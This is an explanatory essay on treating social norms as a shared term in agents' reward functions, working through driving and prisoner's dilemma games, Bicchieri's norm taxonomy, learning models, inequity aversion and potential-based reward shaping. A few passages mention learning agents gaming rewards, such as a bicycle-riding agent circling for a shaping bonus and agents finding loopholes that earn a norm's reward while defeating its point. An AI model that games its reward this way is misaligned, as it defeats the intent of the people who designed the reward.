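# Social Norms as Shared Terms in Agents' Reward Functions

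## Games, rewards and social norms

Social norms are the informal rules that govern how people behave in groups, such as joining the back of the queue or returning a favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes work on them by anthropologists, sociologists, economists, legal scholars and philosophers. Much of that work treats a norm as something a whole group has. A narrower question is what a norm is within a single agent that follows it.

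*Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) defines a norm as an extra term that every agent in a group has in its reward function and expects the others to act on too. This definition uses vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn to act from numerical rewards, and from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

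### One agent

When a driver is heading home, the car's location on the map is the *state*, and turning or going straight are the *actions*. Each action leads to a new state with some probability, since a road may be blocked. A *reward function* assigns a number to every such step, such as −1 for each minute on the road and +20 for arriving. In reinforcement learning, those numbers represent everything the driver wants.

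A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a stream of rewards R₀, R₁, R₂, … is worth R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … at the start. With γ = 0.95, the value Ho and colleagues use, an arrival bonus of 20 that is ten steps away is worth about 12 now.

A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state. Its value is the discounted reward the agent can expect from following it, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Several policies may be optimal. For example, two routes home can take equally long, but a lone driver loses nothing by picking either.

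### Several agents

A *Markov game*, which Ho and colleagues call a stochastic game, can model a road with other drivers. It keeps the states but gives each agent its own actions and reward function. What happens next depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at that step.

With multiple agents, "the optimal policy" no longer has a direct meaning, for two reasons. First, the value of a policy depends on everyone else's policies. Keeping right, for example, works very well if other drivers keep right but is disastrous if they keep left. Second, even someone who could choose every agent's policy would have to decide whose rewards to favor, because the combination that earns one agent the most may earn another very little, and the reward functions don't specify how to weigh one agent's reward against another's. If all the agents have identical rewards,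 the second problem disappears but the first remains.

Game theorists use two weaker notions. A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the most reward, given what it expects the others to do. A *Nash equilibrium*, or *equilibrium* for short, is a combination of policies in which every agent is playing a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. An equilibrium is stable in this sense but can still be bad for every agent.

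### The driving game and the prisoner's dilemma

Two small games show the difference. Each has a single state and lasts one round, so a policy is just a choice of one action. The numbers are *private rewards*, which are what each player gains or loses from the outcome, apart from any norm. Each cell lists the row player's reward first.

In the driving game, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road.

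| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps left** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Keeps right** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

If both drivers keep right, a driver who switches alone reduces their reward from 1 to −10, so this is an equilibrium. Both keeping left is another, for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses a side by tossing a fair coin. Either side then gives the same expected reward, so neither driver can do better by changing strategy, but they crash half the time and the expected reward is −4.5. If the other driver is more likely to choose one side, the best response is to choose that side too.

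The game is a harsher version of one that is central to the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). In Lewis's version, a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) also treats that version as a choice of which side of the road to drive on. Replacing the 0 with −10 makes a mismatch worse but leaves all three equilibria unchanged.

Economists and philosophers call this a *coordination game*. The drivers' interests are fully aligned, but there are several equilibria, and the only difficulty is settling on the same one. The rewards are the same whether everyone drives on the right or on the left.

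The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects, interrogated separately, who can each stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect).

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, defecting earns a player 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Defection is the best response either way, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer the 3 they would each earn if both cooperated. This is a *mixed-motive game* because both players want to escape mutual defection, but each also wants to exploit the other.

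Repetition can change that result. Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects and then always defects. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) to each of them. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which is no better as long as γ is at least one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports a similar argument by the economist Robert Sugden that tit-for-tat could become established among people who keep meeting, such as two academics who swap houses every summer and must each decide whether to leave the other's place tidy. But in a single round with a stranger, there are no later rounds in which a defector could lose out. People sometimes cooperate with strangers anyway, and the private rewards in the table cannot explain why.

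### What counts as a social norm

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) writes that social scientists usually define a norm as a behaviour that a group collectively approves or disapproves of and enforces with sanctions. A *sanction* is a penalty or sign of disapproval for breaking the norm. For social norms it is typically informal, such as gossip or ridicule. Bicchieri also counts praise and status as positive sanctions. Paying one's share into a shared fund is a norm of this kind. Each member would rather keep the money, but the others disapprove if someone does.

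This definition is loose, so it helps to ask whether a regular behaviour would continue if everybody else stopped. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a *habit*. Nearly everyone does it, but not because the neighbours do, and they would carry on if the neighbours stopped. Payments into the kitty, however, would end if others stopped paying. Bicchieri points out that "I did not pay because nobody pays" is a perfectly reasonable excuse where a social norm is concerned.

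The same excuse fails for a *moral principle*. A person who refuses meat on principle will refuse it even when everyone else at the table has ordered steak, and would consider their orders irrelevant. Bicchieri's examples include soldiers who try to excuse killing prisoners by saying that their comrades did it too. She concedes that philosophers dispute whether the line between moral and social norms is sharp. Still, a norm is usually considered moral when people's allegiance to it does not depend on what others do.

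In a *law*, such as a speed limit, the state explicitly sets out a rule, whom it binds and the formal penalty for breaking it, whereas a social norm is often unspoken and usually nobody can say when it began. Both can govern the same conduct. For example, custom often settled which side of the road people kept to before legislators wrote it into law.

The last related concept, and the closest, is *convention*. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms and expects everyone else to conform. Their preferences over the possible outcomes are roughly the same, and each prefers that everyone conform so long as all but one do. There must also be an alternative regularity that they would have been just as willing to follow under the same condition, and all of this must be common knowledge. Keeping right in the driving game meets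 every condition, with keeping left as the alternative. Cooperation in the one-round prisoner's dilemma is not a convention, because a player who expects the other to cooperate would rather defect and get 5.

Bicchieri makes the same distinction. Conventions apply where people's interests align, and social norms apply where an individual's interests conflict, at least potentially, with the group's. She adds that breaking a convention mostly hurts the person who breaks it, whereas breaking a norm hurts others. For example, someone who bows where everyone else shakes hands looks foolish but does little harm to anyone else.

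Driving is hard to classify by this last test, because a driver who swerves to the wrong side leaves both drivers with −10, and other people can be expected to object. Bicchieri treats coordination between two parties as a more ambiguous case, in which sanctions might reasonably appear. Lewis went further and argued that conventions in general tend to become norms, because once a convention is in place, others expect and want each person to conform and will reproach anyone who does not. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, since rational agents could keep up a Lewis convention without ever thinking they ought to follow it.

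So the line between norms and conventions is blurred, and usage blurs it further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives how close to stand to someone in conversation as an example of a norm, while the same encyclopedia's entry on convention gives it as an example of a convention. Ho and colleagues give "drive on the right" as their example of a norm. Their broad usage does no harm as long as one remembers that a norm only has to pick one of several equilibria in the driving game, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it has to get people to do something that is not an equilibrium.

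### Norms as by-products of learning

Well before 2016, computer scientists had an account of how norms arise that didn't rely on this philosophy. In 2007, Sen and Airiau's *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* proposed that norms grow from the bottom up as agents learn from their own encounters. Their agents repeatedly play the same small game, each time with a different member of the population, and Sen and Airiau ask whether the whole population ends up doing the same thing.

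Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, tested this idea with 225 agents on a 15-by-15 grid. The agents played a driving game in which each player received a reward of 4 if both chose the same side of the road and −1 if they chose different sides. They could not tell one partner from another. Some populations used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the value of each action, adjusts that estimate slightly after every encounter, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. These agents also chose an action at random one time in ten. Agents who always choose sides at random average 1.5, and the researchers counted a norm as established once the average reached 3.5. Q-learners reached that level in roughly 100 iterations. Agents using fictitious play, which count their partners' past choices and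 play a best response to them, needed about 50,000. Across runs, populations settled on left and right about equally often.

This explains well how a population can settle on a side of the road without a legislator. But the evidence that a norm exists is an average over 225 agents. Each Q-learner has only a few estimates of its own payoffs, and nothing in it distinguishes a shared rule for driving from a choice that has worked well lately, which is closer to the tooth-brushing case.

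The method also helps little in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. If a fraction q of an agent's partners cooperate, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 4q. Defecting earns 1 + q more, whatever the value of q, so an agent that learns from its own rewards, among partners it cannot recognise, will tend to learn to defect.

Ho and colleagues object to this family of models on two grounds. First, norms in these models are a by-product of the agents' learning, whereas people often aim to establish them. Second, the possible norms are usually single actions from a short list, so the models cannot separate a norm from the movements that carry it out. People seem to learn a norm like "curb your dog" in some abstract form that they can apply on streets they have never walked before. An agent that has only learned the values of going left and right on one road cannot apply the norm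 elsewhere.

Mukherjee and colleagues would not necessarily disagree, since they wanted to build self-adapting societies of artificial agents and expressly did not claim to predict human behavior. But as an account of people, the by-product picture has a further problem, because a norm can be in force while hardly anyone is seen to follow it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik, a people of northern Uganda, hunted alone to avoid having to share their catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and concluded that there was no sharing norm, even though that norm was the reason the hunters avoided company.

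Each hunter, then, had some internal representation of the norm even when his behavior did not show it. This might have been a prediction of what others would demand, a limit on what he could do in their presence, a rule he could have stated or, in Ho and colleagues' view, part of what he wanted.

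## A norm as a term added to every agent's reward

If a norm is part of what an agent wants, it belongs in the reward function with everything else the agent wants. Ho and colleagues put it there as a separate term. In their model, the reward of agent i in state s is:

Rᵢ(s) = R_individualᵢ(s) + R_norm(s)

R_individualᵢ is agent i's private reward, which has the subscript i because it can differ between agents. R_norm is the *norm bias*, the term that represents the norm. It has no subscript i because it is the same for every agent in the group.

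The norm bias is a weighted sum of features of the state:

R_norm(s) = θᵀΦ(s)

For the norm "drive on the right", the state s records everything relevant about the road at one moment, including where each car is. The function Φ (phi) reduces the state to a short list of numbers, called features. For a single car, the features might be whether the car is on the left half of the road, whether its headlights are on, and whether it is raining, each recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. θ (theta) is a list of weights, one for each feature, and θᵀΦ(s) is the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its weight. With weights of −3, 0 and 0, a driver loses 3 for every minute on the left, and headlights and rain make no difference.

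The weight could instead be a bonus for being on the right. This is closer to Ho and colleagues' wording, which describes the norm as a collective preference for states that fit the description "drive on the right". On a long trip, though, a bonus can backfire. The driver heading home loses 1 for each minute on the road and gains 20 on arrival. If she also gets 3 for each minute on the right, her net gain is 2 a minute, and with γ = 0.95, driving in circles forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40. Arriving ends the trip for only 20, so she never goes home. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) warns that methods which modify rewards to teach norms implicitly assume good faith, whereas learning agents tend to find loopholes that earn the reward and defeat the point of the norm. A penalty of 3 for each minute on the left closes this particular loophole because it adds no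 reward for staying on the road.

An agent weighs a penalty of this kind against the rest of its reward, so it breaks the norm when complying would lose it more reward than the penalty would. A driver stuck behind a parked van will wait one minute to avoid spending a minute on the wrong side of the road, but she won't wait ten.

The formula also limits which norms it can express. It depends only on the current state, so it can express "return a favour" only if the state includes a record of past favours. Because it adds features together, "keep right unless overtaking" needs a separate feature for being on the left while not overtaking.

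### Three assumptions

The model assumes that every agent has the same norm bias, with the same features and weights. If the bias subtracts 3 from one driver's reward for a minute of driving on the left, it subtracts 3 from every driver's. The formula lets private rewards differ, but Ho and colleagues studied only collaborative games, in which all the agents have the same private reward too.

It also assumes that each agent includes the bias in its own planning. The agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward, and reward from the norm counts as much as reward from any other source. So a driver who keeps right on an empty road at night is doing what she wants to do.

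Norms could influence people in other ways. Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, place several explanations of compliance within reinforcement learning and ask which cognitive variables a norm might alter. Suppose a driver keeps right only because she expects a fine if she doesn't. The norm has changed her belief about what keeping left leads to, but not her private rewards. If the police leave, she may stop keeping right, whereas a driver with a norm bias still has the same reason to keep right.

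The last assumption is that each agent knows the others will follow the norm. Ho and colleagues take from Bicchieri the idea that a norm is an instruction people both follow and expect others to follow. The formula includes only the first half, since nothing in Rᵢ(s) refers to a belief. As written, R_norm is an *unconditional norm bias*, which applies whatever the others do. The *expectation of compliance*, an agent's belief about how likely others are to follow the norm, is a separate assumption.

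It is also a strong assumption. Knowing that another driver has the same norm bias does not quite guarantee that she will keep right, because a driver with an urgent enough private reason, such as a passenger who needs a hospital, will accept the loss of 3 in reward and drive on the left.

### Joint planning

Ho and colleagues' agents use *joint planning* instead of playing best responses. Each agent works out the best combination of actions for the group, as if a single agent controlled everybody, and then does its own part. Their example is a postal worker who intends to deliver a particular bundle of letters but also thinks of this as her share of how "we" deliver the mail.

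In the driving game, joint planning by the imaginary single agent rules out the two mismatches but gives no reason to prefer both keeping right to both keeping left. Two real drivers can each do the calculation perfectly, break the tie differently, and crash. Adding a norm bias with any penalty for keeping left makes "both keep right" the single best plan, and each driver can work that out alone.

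The same method works in games with many states. The planner treats the joint action of the whole group as a single action, which turns the Markov game into a single-agent problem where the optimal policy is well defined. In the experiments, pairs of people who had to pass each other in a narrow grid behaved more like these joint planners than like best responders.

But this method depends on all agents having the same total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the imaginary agent would again have to decide whose rewards to favour. Ho and colleagues leave competitive games to other work.

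### How features carry a norm to new places

In the passing game that Ho and colleagues used, two players move around a five-by-three grid and can't share a square. This allows 15 × 14 = 210 arrangements, and a policy needs an entry for each. The norm bias needs only six weights, because its six features record only whether each player is above, on or below their goal's row.

A policy for those 210 arrangements also can't be used on a different map, but "above the row of my goal" still applies there, so an agent can keep its weights and plan again to find movements that satisfy the same preference. This is how the model handles a norm like "curb your dog".

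How well the norm carries over to new situations depends on which features the agents use. Suppose a red car drives east along a road every morning and a blue car drives west, each keeping to its right, so the red car is on the south side and the blue car is on the north. Their history fits the norms "keep to your right" and "red takes the south side and blue takes the north" equally well. In the evening they swap directions. If the red driver has learned the first norm and the blue driver the second, both take the north side and meet head-on.

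Ho and colleagues say that people need sufficiently similar features to converge on a norm, and that the features must be expressive enough to specify it. They distinguish *landmark-based* features, which locate an agent relative to something fixed, such as its goal, from *agent-relative* features, which locate it relative to another agent. Their second experiment tested which kind people rely on.

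### Two meanings of "shared"

To say that agents share a norm bias can mean two different things. Let vⱼ be 1 if agent j violates the norm and 0 if it complies, and let c be the cost of a violation. With a *pooled* norm bias, one function counts everyone's violations, and every agent loses the total:

Rᵢ = R_individualᵢ − c(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

With an *own-conduct* norm bias, every agent has the same rule at the same cost but applies it only to itself:

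Rᵢ = R_individualᵢ − cvᵢ

To see the difference, suppose a driver on a keep-right road notices two cars behind her about to pull out to the left. She can stop both by pulling out to the left herself and blocking the way. Suppose also that c is 1 and that her private reward is the same whatever she does.

| | She stays on the right | She pulls out and blocks them |
|---|---|---|
| **Violations by others** | 2 | 0 |
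| **Her own violations** | 0 | 1 |
| **Cost to her, pooled bias** | 2 | 1 |
| **Cost to her, own-conduct bias** | 0 | 1 |

The driver gets more reward by violating the norm if she has a pooled bias, and by complying if she has an own-conduct bias. Two drivers, one with each bias, could sincerely say that they care equally about keeping right.

In many games, both kinds of bias lead an agent to the same action. This happens when the agent's choice doesn't affect whether the others comply, because their violations then add the same penalty to every option. The driving game is an example, since the two drivers choose at the same time.

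The two kinds of bias also imply different attitudes to other people's violations. An agent with a pooled bias would give up some private reward to stop somebody else breaking the norm, while one with an own-conduct bias wouldn't care. Neither seems quite right for people, who object to queue-jumpers but mostly wouldn't jump a queue to prevent two others from doing it. A mixture might fit better. If the driver loses 5 for her own violation and 1 for each of the others', she loses 5 by blocking and 2 by staying put, so she stays on the right. But she would still give up some reward to stop the other cars in a way the norm allows, such as sounding her horn.

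Ho and colleagues' formula seems to use the pooled meaning. R_norm(s) depends on the state of the whole game and has no subscript, so every agent gets the same amount from it in any given state. In the passing game, the features describe both players' positions, so one player's reward can depend on which row the other is on. Joint planning also works most naturally with the pooled meaning. With an own-conduct bias, agent 1 is penalized for v₁ and agent 2 for v₂, so even agents with identical private rewards end up with different total rewards, and the imaginary single agent must again weigh one agent's reward against the other's.

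Their verbal definition suggests the own-conduct meaning, though, because an instruction that each person follows sounds like it concerns that person's own behaviour. The formula could express this meaning with a small change. The weights θ would remain common to all, but each agent would have its own feature function Φᵢ(s), which describes only what agent i is doing. Ho and colleagues don't discuss the choice, and a game in which two people help each other past an obstacle gives them little reason to.

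Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, explicitly choose to penalize each agent for its own conduct. Their agents gather apples in a world with norms such as staying out of other agents' orchards and cleaning a polluted river. A norm in their model is a function that takes one agent's history and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. Agent i loses an amount Cᵢ for a norm that its own history violates, scaled by how confident it is that the norm exists. It loses nothing for other agents' violations, although it assumes that the norms apply to everyone. If an agent could keep two others out of an orchard by trespassing in it, and had nothing else to gain, the penalty would give it a reason to stay out.

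### Team rewards and social preferences

A pooled norm bias is much like a *team reward*, where every agent receives the same number, such as the sum of all the agents' private rewards. But the norm bias measures whether the agents behaved in a certain way rather than how well the group did.

A team reward is enough to make players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If the other player cooperates, cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6, and if the other defects, it raises the total from 2 to 5. But a team reward doesn't help players choose a side in the driving game, where both keeping left and both keeping right give a total of 2. The norm "drive on the right" is a preference for one of these outcomes, which are equally good for the team.

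Team rewards are also hard to learn from. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) note that simply optimising the group's reward fails because of the "lazy agent problem", in which an agent receives the reward for its teammates' work while contributing little.

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes a method similar to the team reward but more elaborate. Evaluators judge how whole episodes turned out for the group, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and each agent learns separately from the predicted rewards. All the agents share this reward model, but it is trained on collective outcomes and has no norm written into it. One version scores each agent's own trajectory, and another scores the joint episode. This resembles the choice between own-conduct and pooled norm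 biases, although both versions learn from judgements about the group.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) closely follows the additive approach. In a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle, one learning agent received only a task reward. Another also received reward terms for three principles that the work attributes to human norms: outcome predictability, value alignment and advantage awareness. The agent with the added terms performed about as well as language-model agents that used the same principles, while the agent with only the task reward did not. This is evidence that such terms can improve coordination, but not that people store norms in the same form.

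*Social preferences* are another way to add something to private reward. They are preferences about what other people get. An altruist's reward goes up when someone else's does, for example by a fraction a of the other person's private reward:

Rᵢ = R_individualᵢ + aR_individualⱼ

Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues took from behavioural economics, penalises differences instead. For two players with private rewards rᵢ and rⱼ, it is:

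Uᵢ = rᵢ − α max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The weight α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much the player dislikes being ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With β = 0.5, that outcome is worth only 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the defector, less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

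Hughes and colleagues adapted this idea to Markov games, where players' rewards may arrive at different times, by having agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. In one game, apples grow only if some of the five agents leave the orchard to clean up waste. A dislike of being ahead helped there because it made free-riding less attractive. In another game, a patch of apples never grows back once the agents strip it bare. A dislike of being behind helped more in that game, even when only one of the five agents had it, because agents with this dislike fined those who took too much.

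Inequity aversion can therefore produce behaviour that looks like following a norm, but it doesn't favour any particular kind of conduct. If all five agents strip the orchard at the same speed, their rewards are equal and the inequity penalty is zero, whereas a norm bias against emptying the orchard would penalise all five. In the driving game, the two drivers always get the same private reward, even when they crash, so inequity aversion has no effect. Altruism doesn't favour either side of the road either. In general, a term that depends only on private rewards has the same value for any two outcomes in which those rewards are the same.

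Norms and social preferences can still overlap, because a norm can be about payoffs, such as "share equally". Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2020), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, go further and treat social preferences as special cases of norms that apply in particular situations. They derive a norm from the payoffs. For each outcome, they add up how much more each player could have had in every other outcome, and they call this total the outcome's dissatisfaction. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 4 for mutual cooperation, 9 if only one player defects and 12 for mutual defection. They then rescale the totals so that the outcome with the least dissatisfaction scores 1 and the one with the most scores −1. Every player uses the same scores.

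This theory makes mutual cooperation the norm, which seems right. In the driving game, however, the dissatisfaction is zero and the score is 1 whether both drivers keep left or both keep right. The theory therefore explains why drivers shouldn't crash, but something other than the payoffs has to explain why they keep right.

### The same term in economics

The idea of adding a norm to people's payoffs is at least two decades older than Ho and colleagues' model. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), distinguish shared strategies, norms and rules. "Drivers keep right" is a shared strategy, "Drivers must keep right" is a norm, and "Drivers must keep right, or else they pay a fine" is a rule. Crawford and Ostrom represent the "must" in a game by adding *delta parameters* to the players' payoffs. These parameters are the amounts a player gains by obeying or loses by disobeying.

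A delta is an own-conduct term because it applies to the player who obeys or disobeys. It covers more than the norm bias because it can include other people's approval or disapproval as well as the player's own guilt or pride. Ho and colleagues' formula has no separate term for other people's reactions.

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), went on to measure such a term. They write the value of an action a as:

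u(a) = V(π(a)) + wN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the action brings, V is how much the person values that money, and N(a) is how socially appropriate people collectively judge the action to be, from −1 to 1. The weight w, which Krupka and Weber call γ, is how much the person cares about norms. Someone with w = 0 considers only the money. N is the same for everyone, but w can vary from person to person, which relaxes Ho and colleagues' assumption that everyone feels the norm equally strongly. N also measures degrees of appropriateness instead of dividing actions into right and wrong. For example, arriving five minutes late is less appropriate at a funeral than at a bar.

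Anyone could explain any behaviour with this formula by choosing N after seeing the behaviour. To prevent this, Krupka and Weber asked one group of people to rate each action in a situation, and paid them for matching other people's ratings, not for reporting their own opinions. They then used the ratings to predict what a different group did.

The second group played versions of the *dictator game*, in which one person decides how to divide some money with another, who has no say. Small changes in how researchers present the game can change how much people give, even if the possible payoffs stay the same. The formula allows for this. Suppose sharing costs a player 5 and w is 4. If sharing scores 1 point higher than keeping the money, the norm is worth only 4, so the player keeps the money. If a different presentation raises the gap to 1.4, the norm is worth 5.6, so the player shares.

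This is roughly what Krupka and Weber found. The ratings tracked how behaviour changed across versions of the game, while none of the leading models of social preferences they considered could directly account for all of these changes. People would give up about $5 to do something socially appropriate rather than inappropriate, and this amount was fairly stable across experiments.

*Modelling social norms* reviews a family of "norm-utility" models, in which people choose the action that maximises a utility function that includes norms. In some of these models, people's personal norms and their beliefs about others also change over time.

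Krupka and Weber's results are good evidence that people weigh a kind of conduct against money, but they don't provide any for Ho and colleagues' assumption that people expect others to comply. Krupka and Weber deliberately chose the dictator game, in which the recipient does nothing, so the person dividing the money has nobody's behaviour to predict.

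## What the added term does to a game

In the dictator game one person chooses, so a norm bias only trades off against money. When several agents choose, the bias also changes how each should respond to the others, which can change the game's equilibria. The calculations below use an unconditional norm bias on each agent's own conduct. A pooled bias would lead to the same equilibria in these games.

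### A bonus for keeping right

Suppose both drivers in the driving game get a bonus b for keeping right, on top of their private rewards. With b = 3, the game becomes:

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps left** | 1, 1 | −10, −7 |
| **Keeps right** | −7, −10 | 4, 4 |

The drivers now prefer both keeping right to both keeping left. But both keeping left is still an equilibrium, since a driver who expects the other to keep left gets 1 by doing the same and −7 by keeping right. Keeping right against someone who keeps left is worth b − 10, which is more than 1 only if b is more than 11. If b is 11 or less, no driver in a population that keeps left gains by switching alone, even if they would all prefer that everyone kept right.

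A small bonus for keeping right still helps drivers who have not settled on a side. If they plan jointly, any bonus breaks the tie. If each driver plays a best response, the bonus means each needs less confidence that the other will keep right before doing the same.

A bonus above 11 removes the left-hand equilibrium, but it also makes a head-on collision on the right worth more to a driver than passing safely on the left. Suppose b is 12 and a French driver takes the ferry to England. Passing an English driver safely on the left is worth 1 to her, and hitting him head-on on the right is worth 2. Real drivers switch sides when they get off the ferry, so if a norm bias keeps them on the right at home, it must be weaker than this or depend on what other drivers do.

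### A cost for defecting

In the prisoner's dilemma, the norm has to overcome private rewards that favour defection. Subtract a cost d from a player's reward whenever that player defects:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − d |
| **Defects** | 5 − d, 0 | 1 − d, 1 − d |

Defecting is better against a cooperator when 5 − d > 3, which means d < 2, and against a defector when 1 − d > 0, which means d < 1.

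| Cost of defecting | Best response to a cooperator | Best response to a defector | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 1** | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| **Between 1 and 2** | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates, one defects |
| **Above 2** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

If the penalty is below 1, the players lose reward for breaking the norm but behave exactly as they would without it. If the penalty is above 2, cooperating is best whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

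When d is between 1 and 2, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. With d = 1.5, a player facing a cooperator gets 3.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets −0.5 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. There is also an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability d − 1, here one half. The players' private rewards then average 2.25 each, up from 1 when both always defect, so a norm too weak to secure full compliance can still benefit a group.

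Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, sorts such games by two temptations, which explain the pattern in the middle range. *Greed* is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and *fear* is the gain from defecting against a defector rather than cooperating. In this prisoner's dilemma, greed is worth 2 (5 rather than 3) and fear is worth 1 (1 rather than 0). The cost d reduces both equally, so fear disappears first. In the middle range, fear is gone but greed remains, which makes the game a *game of chicken*, in which each player wants the other to give way but would rather give way than have neither do so.

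With different rewards, the penalty can remove greed before fear. If the reward were 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 2 for mutual defection, greed would be worth 1 and fear 2. With a penalty of 1.5, each player would want to match the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be equilibria. This is a coordination game, but unlike in the original driving game, the players prefer one equilibrium to the other.

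In *Social norms as choreography*, the economist Herbert Gintis (2010) considers it generally but not always true that social norms turn mixed-motive games into coordination games, as Bicchieri claims. For an unconditional bias, whether the claim holds depends on the sizes of the penalty and the two temptations. A large enough penalty leaves nothing to coordinate, and a moderate one can produce a game of chicken.

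In Chicken, one player has to give way, but a shared norm bias that applies only to cooperating and defecting affects both players in the same way, so it does not by itself settle which one. Liu, Singh and colleagues studied a similar difficulty in teams of two artificial agents in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*. In one task, one agent should gather food while the other stays to repair a shelter, which breaks down with probability 0.3 at each step. They found that agents who each learned their own reward function could specialise better than agents who had to share one. A shared norm can still assign different roles if it depends on something that distinguishes the agents, such as who arrived first.

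### Bonuses that leave the equilibria alone

Engineers also add terms to reward functions, but usually to speed up learning, not to change what the agent ends up doing. An agent rewarded only at its goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so engineers add smaller rewards along the way, which they call *reward shaping*. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a badly chosen bonus can reward an agent for going in circles, and cite an agent learning to ride a bicycle that did this. The driver who earns a bonus for every minute on the right never goes home for the same reason.

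Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids it. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, its reward goes up by

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This Φ is a single number for each state, unlike the list of features that has the same symbol in Ho and colleagues' formula.

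Suppose being on the right has a potential of 3, being on the left has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.95. Moving from left to right earns 2.85, moving from right to left costs 3, and each minute of staying on the right costs 0.15. A driver who starts on the right and stays there forever loses 0.15/(1 − 0.95) = 3 in total. One who moves to the left immediately and stays there also loses 3. The bonuses cancel in this way for any route. Over the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, they add up to

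[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). If the trip ends, the same result holds as long as the final state has a potential of 0. The agent cannot change where it started, so the bonus shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and the optimal policy stays optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also show that, without more knowledge of the environment, an added reward of any other form can lead to a worse policy.

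Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to Markov games. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the remaining agent has a single-agent problem, so the bonuses again change its total by −Φ(s₀) whatever it does. Its best responses therefore stay the same, which means the Nash equilibria do too, regardless of how many agents receive such a bonus.

The agents may still learn to play a different equilibrium. In Devlin and Kudenko's experiment, the first agent chose between a safe path that gave a reward of 9 and a risky one where the reward was 10 if both agents then picked the same action and −10 if they didn't. Agents that used Q-learning without shaping settled on matching 72% of the time. When the potentials favoured a match, this rose to 100%. When the potentials favoured a mismatch, the agents never settled on matching or mismatching, but took the safe path, which is also an equilibrium.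 Agents given a bonus of 30 that was not potential-based for reaching the mismatch did learn to mismatch.

Potentials can have this effect because they influence which actions an agent tries while it is learning. Devlin and Kudenko prove that, for agents like these, adding a potential is equivalent to starting with higher estimates for the favoured states. A potential-based norm would therefore work like a first guess about what is worth doing, and experience could later correct it.

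Ho and colleagues' norm bias need not take this form, because it is supposed to change what agents want. It rewards or penalises an agent for as long as it is in a certain kind of state. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same distinction between rewarding the current value of a quantity and rewarding an improvement in it. An ordinary norm bias penalises a driver more for ten minutes on the left than for one minute, whereas a potential-based version adds the same total in both cases.

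If a norm bias had the potential-based form, it could not make cooperation an equilibrium in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, however large it was. Two joint planners choosing between left and right would still find both plans equally good. The bias could only help agents settle on one of the existing equilibria while they were still learning.

### Norms without new preferences

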